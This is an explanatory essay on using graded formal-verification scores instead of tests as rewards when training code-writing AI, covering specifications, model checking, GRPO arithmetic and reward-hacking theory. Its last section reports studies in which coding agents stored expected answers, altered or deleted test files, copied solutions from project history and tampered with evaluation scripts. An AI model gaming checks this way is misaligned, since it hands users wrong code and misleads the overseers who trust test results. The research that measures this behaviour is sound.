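# Graded formal-verification scores as a replacement for test-based rewards in training code-writing AI

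## Tests, formal specifications and the scores built from them

Code-writing AI systems are language models that turn a description of a task into a program. Developers commonly improve them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many programs, an automatic procedure gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring programs more likely. The reward usually comes from tests, which run the program on a few chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Test-based rewards take little compute and need no human judge. However, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* that a test suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, so a model can get the full reward for programs that are wrong on the rest.

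Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its author intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a mistake in how people specified the task, and consider the learning algorithm to be working as it should. A stronger algorithm may make the problem worse because it can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

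One proposed remedy replaces the tests with a formal specification, which states in logic what the program must guarantee, and a tool that checks the program against it for every possible input. Developers can use the tool's result as a simple pass or fail, or turn it into a graded score that also ranks the failed attempts. Whether such scores can replace tests in training, and whether they would prevent specification gaming, depends on details that a very small programming task can show.

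### The largest element of a list

The task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list of whole numbers. A programmer might write three tests for it:

```python
assert largest([3, 1, 4, 1, 5]) == 5
assert largest([7]) == 7
assert largest([2, 9, 9]) == 9
```

The following program passes all three by looking the answers up.

```python
def largest(a):
    stored = {(3, 1, 4, 1, 5): 5, (7,): 7, (2, 9, 9): 9}
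    return stored.get(tuple(a), 0)
```

For the list [8, 6] it returns 0, yet a reward computed from the three tests is the same for this program as for a correct one. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic weakness of unit tests in training as the risk that the model ends up optimising to pass them instead of solving the underlying task. A fourth test would catch this table of answers, but a table with four entries would pass all four tests.

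A formal specification describes the right answer without listing cases. It has a precondition, which limits the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, use this same task as their illustration. The precondition is that the list *a* is not empty. The postcondition on the result *m* joins two requirements:

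$$m \in a \quad\text{and}\quad m \ge x \ \text{ for every } x \in a$$

The membership requirement makes the result an element of the list, and the upper-bound requirement makes it at least as large as every element, so together they permit only one answer for each list. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example program for the verification language Dafny, includes a short lemma in which Dafny proves that any two numbers meeting both requirements are equal. Prasetya and colleagues call such a postcondition full, meaning that it accepts every output of a correct program and rejects every wrong output. They also observe that a formal specification need not use mathematical notation, as long as a computer can interpret it. A Python function that takes the input and the output and returns true or false qualifies. Running that function on sampled inputs is still testing, though, and the guarantee for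 all inputs comes from the proof tool.

A specification that leaves out either requirement accepts wrong programs. Without membership, a program may return 100 for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], an example that *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to show what a weak specification lets through. If the numbers are never negative, a program that adds up the whole list meets the upper-bound requirement on every input, and a verifier would correctly certify it. Without the upper bound, as Prasetya and colleagues note, a program that returns the smallest element goes undetected. A program that returns the first element, which takes one line and no loop, would also pass. The weakest possible postcondition is "true", which every program satisfies.

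Accidental omissions are more likely in longer formulas than this one. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had language models write formal specifications for programming problems. One problem called for pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1, but a model's specification only checked that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Agarwal and colleagues warn that weak postconditions could allow a verifier to approve incorrect code. According to the official Dafny guide, the language replaces the burden of writing code without bugs with that of writing annotations without bugs. A program can satisfy its formal specification and still not do the intended task.

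### Model checkers

The list program runs once and stops. Much software, such as a communication protocol or a vending machine controller, never stops, and its correctness depends on the order of events over time. Model checking can verify such systems. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France developed it independently in the early 1980s. In *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis explain that a model checker takes a system with finitely many states and a property written in temporal logic, a logic for statements about how a system behaves over time. It searches all the states and either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property.

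The system takes the form of an automaton, a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are the possible steps between them. *Model Checking* (Clarke and Lerda, 2007) gives the example of an alarm clock with four states (off, on, ringing and snoozed). An arrow leads from ringing to snoozed, but none leads from on to snoozed, because an alarm must ring before anyone can snooze it. A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the arrows. In the widely used computation tree logic (CTL), a property combines two letters. The first shows whether the property covers all paths (A) or at least one (E), and the second shows whether it holds in every state on the path (G) or in at least one (F).

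| Formula | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AG *p* | always *p*, on every path | the clock is never ringing and snoozed at once |
| AF *p* | eventually *p*, on every path | a waiting process gets its turn |
| EF *p* | *p* at some point, on some path | the clock can reach the snoozed state |

The operators can be nested. AG(request → AF answer) means that every request eventually gets an answer, and AG EF start means that the system can always return to its starting state.

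To decide EF *p*, the tool marks every state in which *p* holds, then every state with an arrow into a marked state, and repeats the second step until it adds nothing new. The property holds if the initial states are marked. The procedure for AF *p* is the same, except that the second step marks a state only when all its arrows lead to marked states. The number of states is finite, so the process must end. AG *p* holds exactly when no path leads to a state without *p*, and if such a path exists, it is the counterexample. A failed EF property is less informative, since no single path can show that a state is unreachable.

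Exhaustive checking is difficult because a system built from *n* parallel components with *m* states each can have up to *m* to the power *n* states. This problem is known as state explosion, and much of the research since the 1980s has gone into compact ways of representing so many states.

Temporal properties fall into two broad kinds. A safety property states that nothing bad happens ("the machine never serves coffee without payment"), and a finite run is enough to show a violation. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens ("a customer who pays gets coffee"), and only an endless run can violate it, typically one that loops forever without reaching the good state. The programming newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Conditional properties have a similar weakness, since "every request gets an answer"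 is true of a system in which no request can ever arrive. Meeting a property because its condition never arises, or because it demands almost nothing, is called vacuous satisfaction. A vending machine that never sells anything could therefore score fairly well on a list made up mostly of safety properties.

### Program verifiers

Lists can have any length and hold any numbers, so the list program has no finite set of states to search. Program verifiers check such code by proof, without running it. Examples are Verus for Rust, Nagini for Python, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier breaks the program and its specification into proof obligations, which are logical conditions that must all hold before it accepts the program, and passes them to an automatic SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver.

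Loops are the hard part, because the verifier cannot follow a loop through an unknown number of rounds. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each round. A correct list program stores the first element in *m*, sets a position *i* to 0, and walks along the list, replacing *m* whenever it comes to something larger. Its invariant is that *m* is in the list, that *i* does not exceed the list's length, and that *m* is at least as large as every element before position *i*. Several obligations follow:

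- The invariant holds at the start. The list is not empty, so *m* is in it, and no elements come before position 0.
- One round preserves it. If the element at position *i* is larger than *m*, it becomes the new *m*; otherwise *m* was already large enough.
- When the loop ends, *i* equals the length of the list, so the invariant covers every element and the postcondition follows.
- The program never reads beyond the end of the list.
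- The loop terminates, because the distance from *i* to the end shrinks in every round.

Ma and colleagues sort obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions at each call, run-time errors such as an index out of bounds, loop invariants, and termination. When a proof fails, the verifier lists the obligations it could not prove and where they arose, which makes a graded score possible.

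Wilf and colleagues describe the Verus verifier as sound but not complete. This means that any program it accepts meets its specification on every permitted input, but it may also reject a correct program, usually because the proof is missing something the verifier needs. The list program above, for example, is correct but would fail without its invariant. A model trained against a verifier must therefore produce both a program and enough of a proof for the verifier to check it, and a failure may lie in either.

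### How a score changes what gets written

A verdict on one program improves nothing by itself. Two families of methods turn scores into better programs, and both have used formal ones.

Genetic programming makes altered copies of one or more candidate programs (many versions also recombine parts of two candidates), scores the copies and keeps the best. The score is called fitness. According to Johnson (2007), in *Genetic Programming with Fitness based on Model Checking*, fitness typically comes from running the programs on sample data, which gives no formal assurance about any other input. Johnson's experiments took fitness from a model checker instead. In each generation, the algorithm makes 20 mutated copies of the current automaton, counts how many temporal properties each copy satisfies, and keeps the copy with the highest count. This kind of selection uses only the order of the scores,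 so if all 20 copies tie, the choice among them is arbitrary.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator and keeps no candidates. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and draws each one according to probabilities that depend on what came before, so the whole model amounts to a rule that produces programs with certain probabilities. In this role researchers call it the policy. Training samples programs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the tokens of good programs become more probable and those of bad ones less so. "Good" here needs a point of comparison. An older method trained a second model, of about the same size, to predict the reward a program should expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dispensed with it. Their method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the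 same task and compares them with one another. If the attempts receive rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. Every token of the attempt receives this one number, including tokens in lines that had no influence on the outcome. Two further terms limit how far a single update can move the policy and how far the policy can drift from a reference model.

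If one of eight attempts succeeds under a pass/fail reward (1 for success, 0 for failure), the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt therefore gets an advantage of about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If the lookup-table program is the only one to pass the three tests, it gets the same 2.65 that a correct program would have. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the update depends on the spread of rewards within the group, however many attempts were wrong. Partial scores for the eight failures would restore some spread and give the better ones positive advantages.

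### Four kinds of reward

A reward for code can check the program against tests or a formal specification, and either check can be scored as pass/fail or graded. A graded test score might be the share of tests passed, and a graded formal score the share of properties or proof obligations satisfied. The following scores are for three programs for the list task, checked against the three tests and against the full postcondition, in which membership and upper bound each count for half.

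| Program | Tests, pass/fail | Tests, graded | Formal, pass/fail | Formal, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct loop with its invariant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First element of the list | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

The stored answers and the correct loop get different scores only in the formal columns, and grading the tests does not change that. The first-element program gets partial credit only in the graded columns, whether the score is based on tests or on the formal specification. If the specification's author forgets the upper bound, the first-element program scores 1 in both formal columns but still scores below 1 on the tests.

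Published experiments may cover only a few of the four kinds of reward in this table. Ma and colleagues compare two directly by training one model on a graded verifier score and another on the same verifier's pass/fail verdict, with all other settings identical. In a further experiment, where the model must also repair a real code repository, they use a graded test score but run no pass/fail version for comparison. That score is the share of failing tests that a repair fixes minus the share of working tests that it breaks. Wilf and colleagues train on a verifier's pass/fail verdict. Johnson counts satisfied properties and runs no test-scored search for comparison.

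The gaps limit what anyone can conclude from a good result. An experiment that replaces all-or-nothing tests with a graded verifier score makes two changes, and an improvement could come from either. Ma and colleagues keep the verifier fixed and vary only the grading, which isolates the effect of grading but does not show whether a graded test score would have done as well.

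## Theory: what grading changes and what it leaves unchanged

A reward for code can fail in two unrelated ways. It can give its top score to a program that does not do the intended task, or it can give every failed attempt the same score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. A reward's *validity* is how strongly a top score implies that the program does the intended task, and its *density* is the extent to which it ranks failed attempts. An experienced engineer's yes or no would have high validity and no density. A reward based on the number of lines in a program would be dense, because it ranks nearly all attempts, but it would have almost no validity.

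Ma and colleagues similarly distinguish density from what they call integrity, which requires the model to return the specification unchanged and to prove each obligation instead of assuming it. Validity is more demanding than integrity, because a program can pass their integrity audit and still fail at the intended task if the original specification was too weak.

### What a top score implies

A program verifier covers the inputs that tests miss, but this improves validity only relative to the given specification. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, distinguishes that specification from the one that would capture the intended task. A proof does not establish that the two match, so this depends on whoever wrote the specification. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers,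 note the same limit for the proof checker Lean, which certifies a formal statement but cannot check whether it encodes the problem its author had in mind.

Grading does not remove this limit. If a graded score reaches its maximum exactly when the verifier accepts, the same programs get the top score as under pass/fail, however the lower scores are assigned. If the specification for the list task lacks the membership requirement, splitting the other requirement into ten separately scored obligations would not lower the score of the program that adds up the whole list.

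### How often a group teaches anything

Density matters because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of attempts. If each of *K* attempts at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p*<sup>*K*</sup> and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Under a pass/fail reward the advantages are zero in both cases, so the chance that a group contributes to the update is

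$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

| Success rate *p* | Groups of 8 that teach something | Groups of 64 that teach something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one that it solves 1% of the time. At 1%, a developer has to sample about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 programs, for each informative group. Larger groups are informative more often, but groups of 64 produce slightly fewer informative groups per sampled program.

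Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the uninformative groups silent. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they put the silent share at 44% for groups of eight. They also prove that when *k* of *G* attempts succeed, the size of the update is proportional to √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, which is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for four. A lone success therefore still produces an update two thirds as large as an even split does, and the main problem with hard tasks is that successes are rare. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reached the same conclusion by following 901 prompts through five training runs with groups of eight. Hard prompts differed from the others mainly in how often they produced a usable update, and the data did not support the rival explanation that GRPO's scaling had weakened their updates.

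DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and samples others in their place. This avoids empty updates, but it also drops the tasks at which the model always fails. A graded score can keep those tasks in training because failed attempts can get different scores. If failures fall into two equally likely levels, eight failures will all get the same score only 2 times in 256. But if every attempt gets stuck on the same proof obligation, the scores are still identical and the group still produces no update.

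Evolutionary search needs dense rewards for a similar reason. Johnson's experiments used 20 mutated copies per generation. If each copy had a 0.001 chance of success, no copy would pass in 98% of generations, and a pass/fail fitness score would leave the choice among them arbitrary.

At a success rate of 1%, however, more than nine groups in ten contain no success, and the updates that grading adds for these groups can only teach the model to produce failing attempts that score higher. Whether this makes success more likely depends on how well the partial score tracks progress, which the verifier's soundness does not guarantee.

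### How GRPO magnifies partial credit

Keeping partial credit small to avoid rewarding failure is largely ineffective under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In Tan's first training run, a program that compiled but could not be proved received 0.1, compared with 1 for a proved one.

Multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. If seven programs compile without a proof and score 0.1 each, and an eighth does not compile and scores 0, the mean is 0.0875 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. The seven then get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. If seven programs are fully proved and score 1 each, and an eighth fails and scores 0, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, but the advantages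 are the same.

Partial credit works much better when a group contains a success. In a group with one proved program, four that only compile and three that do not compile, the advantages are about +2.62, −0.24 and −0.56 respectively, so training correctly lowers the probability of the programs that only compile. Partial credit causes problems in groups without a success, which are the large majority on hard tasks.

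Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can make a small credit for compiling reverse the direction of learning. For example, suppose 1% of a policy's programs are proved, 90% only compile and 9% are broken, and training can adjust the probability of each outcome separately. In the 8% of groups of eight that include a proved program, the update favours it. But in about half of all groups, some programs compile, some do not and none is proved, so the update shifts probability away from both proved and broken programs towards those that only compile. Averaged over all possible groups, a small update makes a proved program *less* likely. Without the division, the average update makes it more likely. A real language model does not adjust its options separately, and practice in writing code that compiles may well help it with proofs, which is the hope behind partial credit. Even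 so, a small credit can have a large effect, and Tan's first run did drift towards programs that compiled without a proof.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, produced a severe version of the problem in language models acting as agents in simulated environments. The agents earned a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. Wang proves that in a group where every attempt fails, and where the extra reward accounts for most of the spread, its coefficient cancels out of the advantage. In the household environment ALFWorld, runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed to success rates of at most 1%, while the agents' predictions became almost perfect. Removing only the division restored the success rate of ordinary training. A control with random noise of the same variance suggests that the collapse also depended on a signal the agents could game,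 in this case by seeking out situations that were easy to predict. These were not coding tasks, but credit for compiling can be gamed in a comparable way, since a program with a nearly empty body may compile.

Dividing by a group's standard deviation can magnify the smallest difference between fractional rewards many times over, but pass/fail rewards are largely immune. For groups of eight, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that the division stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant when rewards are 0 or 1. The paper studies recommendation systems, where the reward was the share of people who had named an item. In what it treats as a worst case, one person's vote out of 40 could count as much as all 40. One model diverged under such rewards, while another, trained with an added control on length, did fine.

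The obvious fix is to omit the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised the division for giving questions unequal weight. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), omitting it improved results when the reward was a noisy score from a learned model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and accurate. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, however, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. A large bonus for a complete proof, such as the 2 points that Ma and colleagues add to their obligation-based score, protects only the groups in which some attempt earns it.

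### When a higher score can go with worse work

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising one reward could lower another. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one of their examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because the uncounted kitchen is worth no more than either counted room.

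Their main theorem is discouraging because it shows that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. But over any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every reward can be paired with a non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently, and the pair is still unhackable.

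The list task shows where the difference comes from. Its graded formal scores were 1 for the correct loop, 1/2 for the first-element program and 0 for the stored answers, and only the loop does the intended task. The score never places a worse program above a better one, and anyone choosing among these three programs can rely on it. A policy, however, writes each program with some probability:

| Policy | Intended task done | Average graded score | Average pass/fail score |
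|---|---|---|---|
| 40% correct loop, 60% stored answers | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% correct loop, 90% first element | 10% | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Moving from the upper policy to the lower one raises the graded score but cuts the success rate to a quarter. The pass/fail score, here based on a full postcondition, falls with the success rate. Grading can therefore reduce validity by introducing a conflict between average score and average success that the pass/fail score did not have.

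How much this matters is debatable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and stress that a hackable score is far from certain to be hacked, since training may never pass through the pair of policies that the score misranks. In the example, partial credit can lead training through worse policies, but the policy with the highest possible graded score still writes the correct loop every time. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard, under which hacking occurs only when the optimised policy does worse at the true task than the policy that training started from. By that standard, the graded score for the list task is harmless as long as the postcondition is full. If the postcondition omits the upper bound, a policy that always returns the first element gets the maximum score and never does the task. The score is then hackable by the looser standard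 too, whether or not it is graded, provided the original policy sometimes succeeded.

### Partial credit that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning has an older theory of harmless hints. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that guide a learner towards its goal, a practice known as shaping, and traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards of the wrong form. The right form starts from a potential Φ, a number attached to each state. A move from state *s* to state *s′* then earns

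$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount applied to future rewards. Adding such payments never changes which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that the form is necessary: any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

For example, suppose an agent revises a proof over several drafts, and the potential is the share of obligations proved so far, without discounting. A first draft that proves 2 of 5 obligations earns 0.4, and a second that proves 4 of 5 earns another 0.4. When the agent submits and the episode ends, the potential returns to zero and the agent loses 0.8. These shaping rewards sum to zero for every final program, so they cannot make an incomplete proof more attractive than a complete one.

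A graded score for the final program is not subtracted later, so an agent that proves 4 of 5 obligations keeps its 0.8. This can change which policy is best. For example, a cautious approach might always prove four of the five obligations but never the last, while a bold approach completes the proof half the time and otherwise proves nothing. Under pass/fail, the cautious approach scores 0 and the bold one averages 0.5. Under the graded score, the cautious approach wins by 0.8 to 0.5. Adding a bonus of 2 for complete proofs raises the bold approach to 1.5, which restores the right order. But if the bold approach worked only one time in five, it would average 0.6 and still rank below the cautious one. The bonus lowers the success rate the bold approach needs to rank first, but doesn't remove that threshold. The conflict disappears if the policy can reliably complete every proof.

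Adding a deduction that cancels the partial credit would be pointless in the usual form of GRPO, which gives every token of an attempt the same total reward. All failed attempts would have the same total as before, and a group of eight failures would again provide no training signal. Partial credit therefore makes the signal denser in such training only by breaking the condition that made it harmless. Scoring each step separately avoids the cancellation, but GRPO then divides the individual step rewards by the standard deviation, which the theorem does not cover. Wang's rewards were almost exactly differences in potential, and their total could never exceed the coefficient, but the theorem did not apply to them because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions.

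### Verifiers that make mistakes

The argument so far has assumed that the checker's verdict is correct. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a checker that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. They observe that many developers reduce rewards to 0 and 1 to make the checker harder to game, a precaution that is lost with a graded score.

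If the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*, the average reward is 1 − *b* for a right answer and *a* for a wrong one. The difference between them shrinks from 1 to *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*. One of the two corrections by Cai and colleagues removes the resulting bias, in effect by subtracting *a* from every reward and dividing by *J*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.5 and a rejected one about −0.17, so the average is exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The other correction needs only the false-rejection rate *b*, which a small language model can estimate during training by rechecking some rejected answers.

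Rad, Filom and colleagues derive in *Rate or Fate?* that, without any correction, learning goes in the right direction when *J* is positive, stalls when it is zero and reverses when it is negative. Moderate noise should therefore mainly slow learning. Experiments support the prediction about direction more firmly than the one about speed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added false acceptances and rejections while training two small models on school mathematics, and the loss of accuracy persisted despite much more computation.

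This theory fits one kind of verifier error quite well. When a verifier rejects a correct program for lack of a complete proof, the false rejection mostly removes learning signal. The theory fits weak specifications less well, because they lead the verifier to accept programs that fail the intended task. These false acceptances are systematic, since a program that exploits a clause missing from the specification passes every time.

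In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by planting errors in a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. Random errors slowed training but left the final result about the same. They then made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and accuracy levelled off too low. When it was "python", the model learned to write code with an invented output, and according to Gupta and Joshi accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. The share of wrong answers that the checker accepted at the start did not predict these outcomes, because it grew as the model learned to trigger the error. A developer who samples programs from an untrained model and finds few that exploit the specification therefore learns little about how the trained model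 will behave. The corrections for noise are not an obvious remedy, because they assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

A weak specification does not always cause serious harm, because training reinforces a loophole only if the model finds it often enough. Gupta and Joshi describe one set of leaky programming tests that inflated the training reward without harming accuracy on new tasks. But almost any model can find a loophole such as returning a constant.

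### A checked program and a trained policy

Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can use the same score and deliver different things. A search delivers one program, and the verifier has checked that program. Poor grading can waste the search's time or leave it stuck at a partial solution, but it cannot make the final verdict false. (If the search runs out of time with 14 of 15 properties satisfied, the guarantee covers those 14.)

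Training produces a policy, and the verifier has checked some of the programs that the policy wrote during training. Nobody has proved anything about the programs it will write later, many of them for tasks with no formal specification. A high rate of verified programs is therefore statistical evidence about the policy, and its value depends on how closely later tasks resemble the training tasks. For this reason, success with a formal fitness function in evolutionary search is weak evidence about formal rewards in training. The results on hackability also support this conclusion. The main theorem rules out nearly all harmless graded scores for training, which adjusts probabilities continuously, but such scores can exist for a search, which picks from a finite list of candidates.

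A weak specification harms both search and training. A search may return one bad program, which a person can read before using it. Training may reinforce a model's tendency to satisfy the specification through shortcuts, and that tendency could carry over to tasks where no one is checking for it.

A defender of formal rewards can reply that the verifier can still be used after training. Tan describes best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes several candidates and the system keeps the first one that verifies. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time would produce at least one verified program in eight independent attempts about 94% of the time. Each program that reaches the user then has the same guarantee as one found by search, and flaws in the training reward mostly affect how many attempts are needed. This is a good answer when each new task comes with a specification worth proving,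 but for ordinary programming requests someone would first have to write that specification.

The defender can also cite Ma and colleagues' finding that their trained models improved even with a language and verifier not used in training. But success was again measured by whether a verifier accepted the code, so the result is more direct evidence of a general skill at writing provable code than of a general tendency to do what the user intended.

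A third reply is to train only on specifications that capture the task. When Tan filtered out weak and leaky specifications, high scores became harder to get through shortcuts, but successes also became rarer, which left less signal to learn from. Grading helps most here because it restores some of that signal, provided the partial score is hard to raise without real progress towards a proof. Skalse and colleagues recommend that developers who train on learned reward functions do so in a controlled setting and validate the resulting policy before deploying it. The same advice applies to a policy trained on a verifier's scores. For tasks without a formal specification, that validation would have to rely on tests and human review.

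## Evidence that test-based scores are gamed

Programs that pass every test without doing the intended task existed before language models. GenProg, an automated program repair system introduced in 2009, used genetic programming to search for a patch, a small change to the code, that made a buggy program pass all its tests. It scored candidate patches by a weighted count of the tests passed, which is a graded test score. GenProg's developers reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined these patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They found that some of the original test scripts checked that the program exited normally but didn't check its output. After they corrected the scripts, GenProg had passing patches for 18 bugs and correct patches for 2. Of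 its 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, which found passing patches for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for 3.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, gave repair tools one of two independent test suites for small student-written programs and kept the other for evaluation. Many patches that passed the first suite failed tests in the second, and some broke behaviour the buggy program had got right. Smith and colleagues called this overfitting. The repair tool GenProg could only rearrange code already in the program, whereas language models can write anything, and many now work as coding agents that read and edit files and run commands on their own.

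### How coding agents game tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the script that ran them. An agent could therefore store the expected answers in its program or edit the test files. Gabor and colleagues hid up to 30% of each problem's tests and had people review every suspicious solution. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the results were as follows:

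| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Genuine but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Stored answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

A heuristic here is a program that works for some inputs and returns a guess for the rest, such as 0 whenever the input is large. Gabor and colleagues consider heuristics undesirable but don't call them reward hacking, because some are genuine attempts to solve the problem. They also treat the deletions separately, because Gemini's solutions were correct in those cases and it had probably learned to clean up after finishing.

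Outright cheating was thus rare on sound problems. The other nine problems had faulty tests, some of which demanded one arbitrary answer where several were valid. The agents stored answers on two to four of them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that tests can lead to gaming when they reject correct work, as well as when they accept wrong work.

Hidden tests were poor at detecting gaming. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every hidden test, while four genuine solutions by the three agents passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Most of the gamed solutions also failed some visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden results could not expose them. Language models that read the finished code did much better, and the best two made no mistakes on the sound problems, although there were only 12 cases to find.

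*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests differently and reports much larger numbers. It sets agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check combinations of features that the written description already requires. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test may do both in one query. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with task size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

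Zhao and colleagues are too broad in treating the whole gap as reward hacking, because an agent that honestly tries to make its features work together and fails leaves the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill. Some cases are clearly reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and returned stored results. The distinction matters less for a developer who trains on the visible score, because that score rewards the failure whatever its cause.

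*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides evidence from actual training. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, trains agents to fix bugs from real software projects, with a pass/fail reward from tests. It had already removed later versions of the code from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task did not need it. An automated review of one model's attempts still found that the agent fitted its patch to the visible tests in 30% of attempts, searched the project's history in 21%, and interfered with the evaluation scripts in 8%. Attempts with these behaviours succeeded less often than the average of 60%, but the 4% of attempts in which the agent found and copied a finished solution succeeded 72% of the time.

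These are only weak correlations, and agents may turn to shortcuts when a task is hard, which would lower the success rate of any shortcut. Still, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever coincides with reward, so training seems more likely to increase copying than the other behaviours listed. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides further evidence that training plays a part. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without that training, exploited the same tasks much less.

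### Wrong programs that real tests accept

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write patches meant to pass a task's tests without fixing its bug. The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bugs in Python projects. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference fix on additional inputs and counted the task as hackable if the two behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One passing patch worked only for the file names that appeared in the tests.

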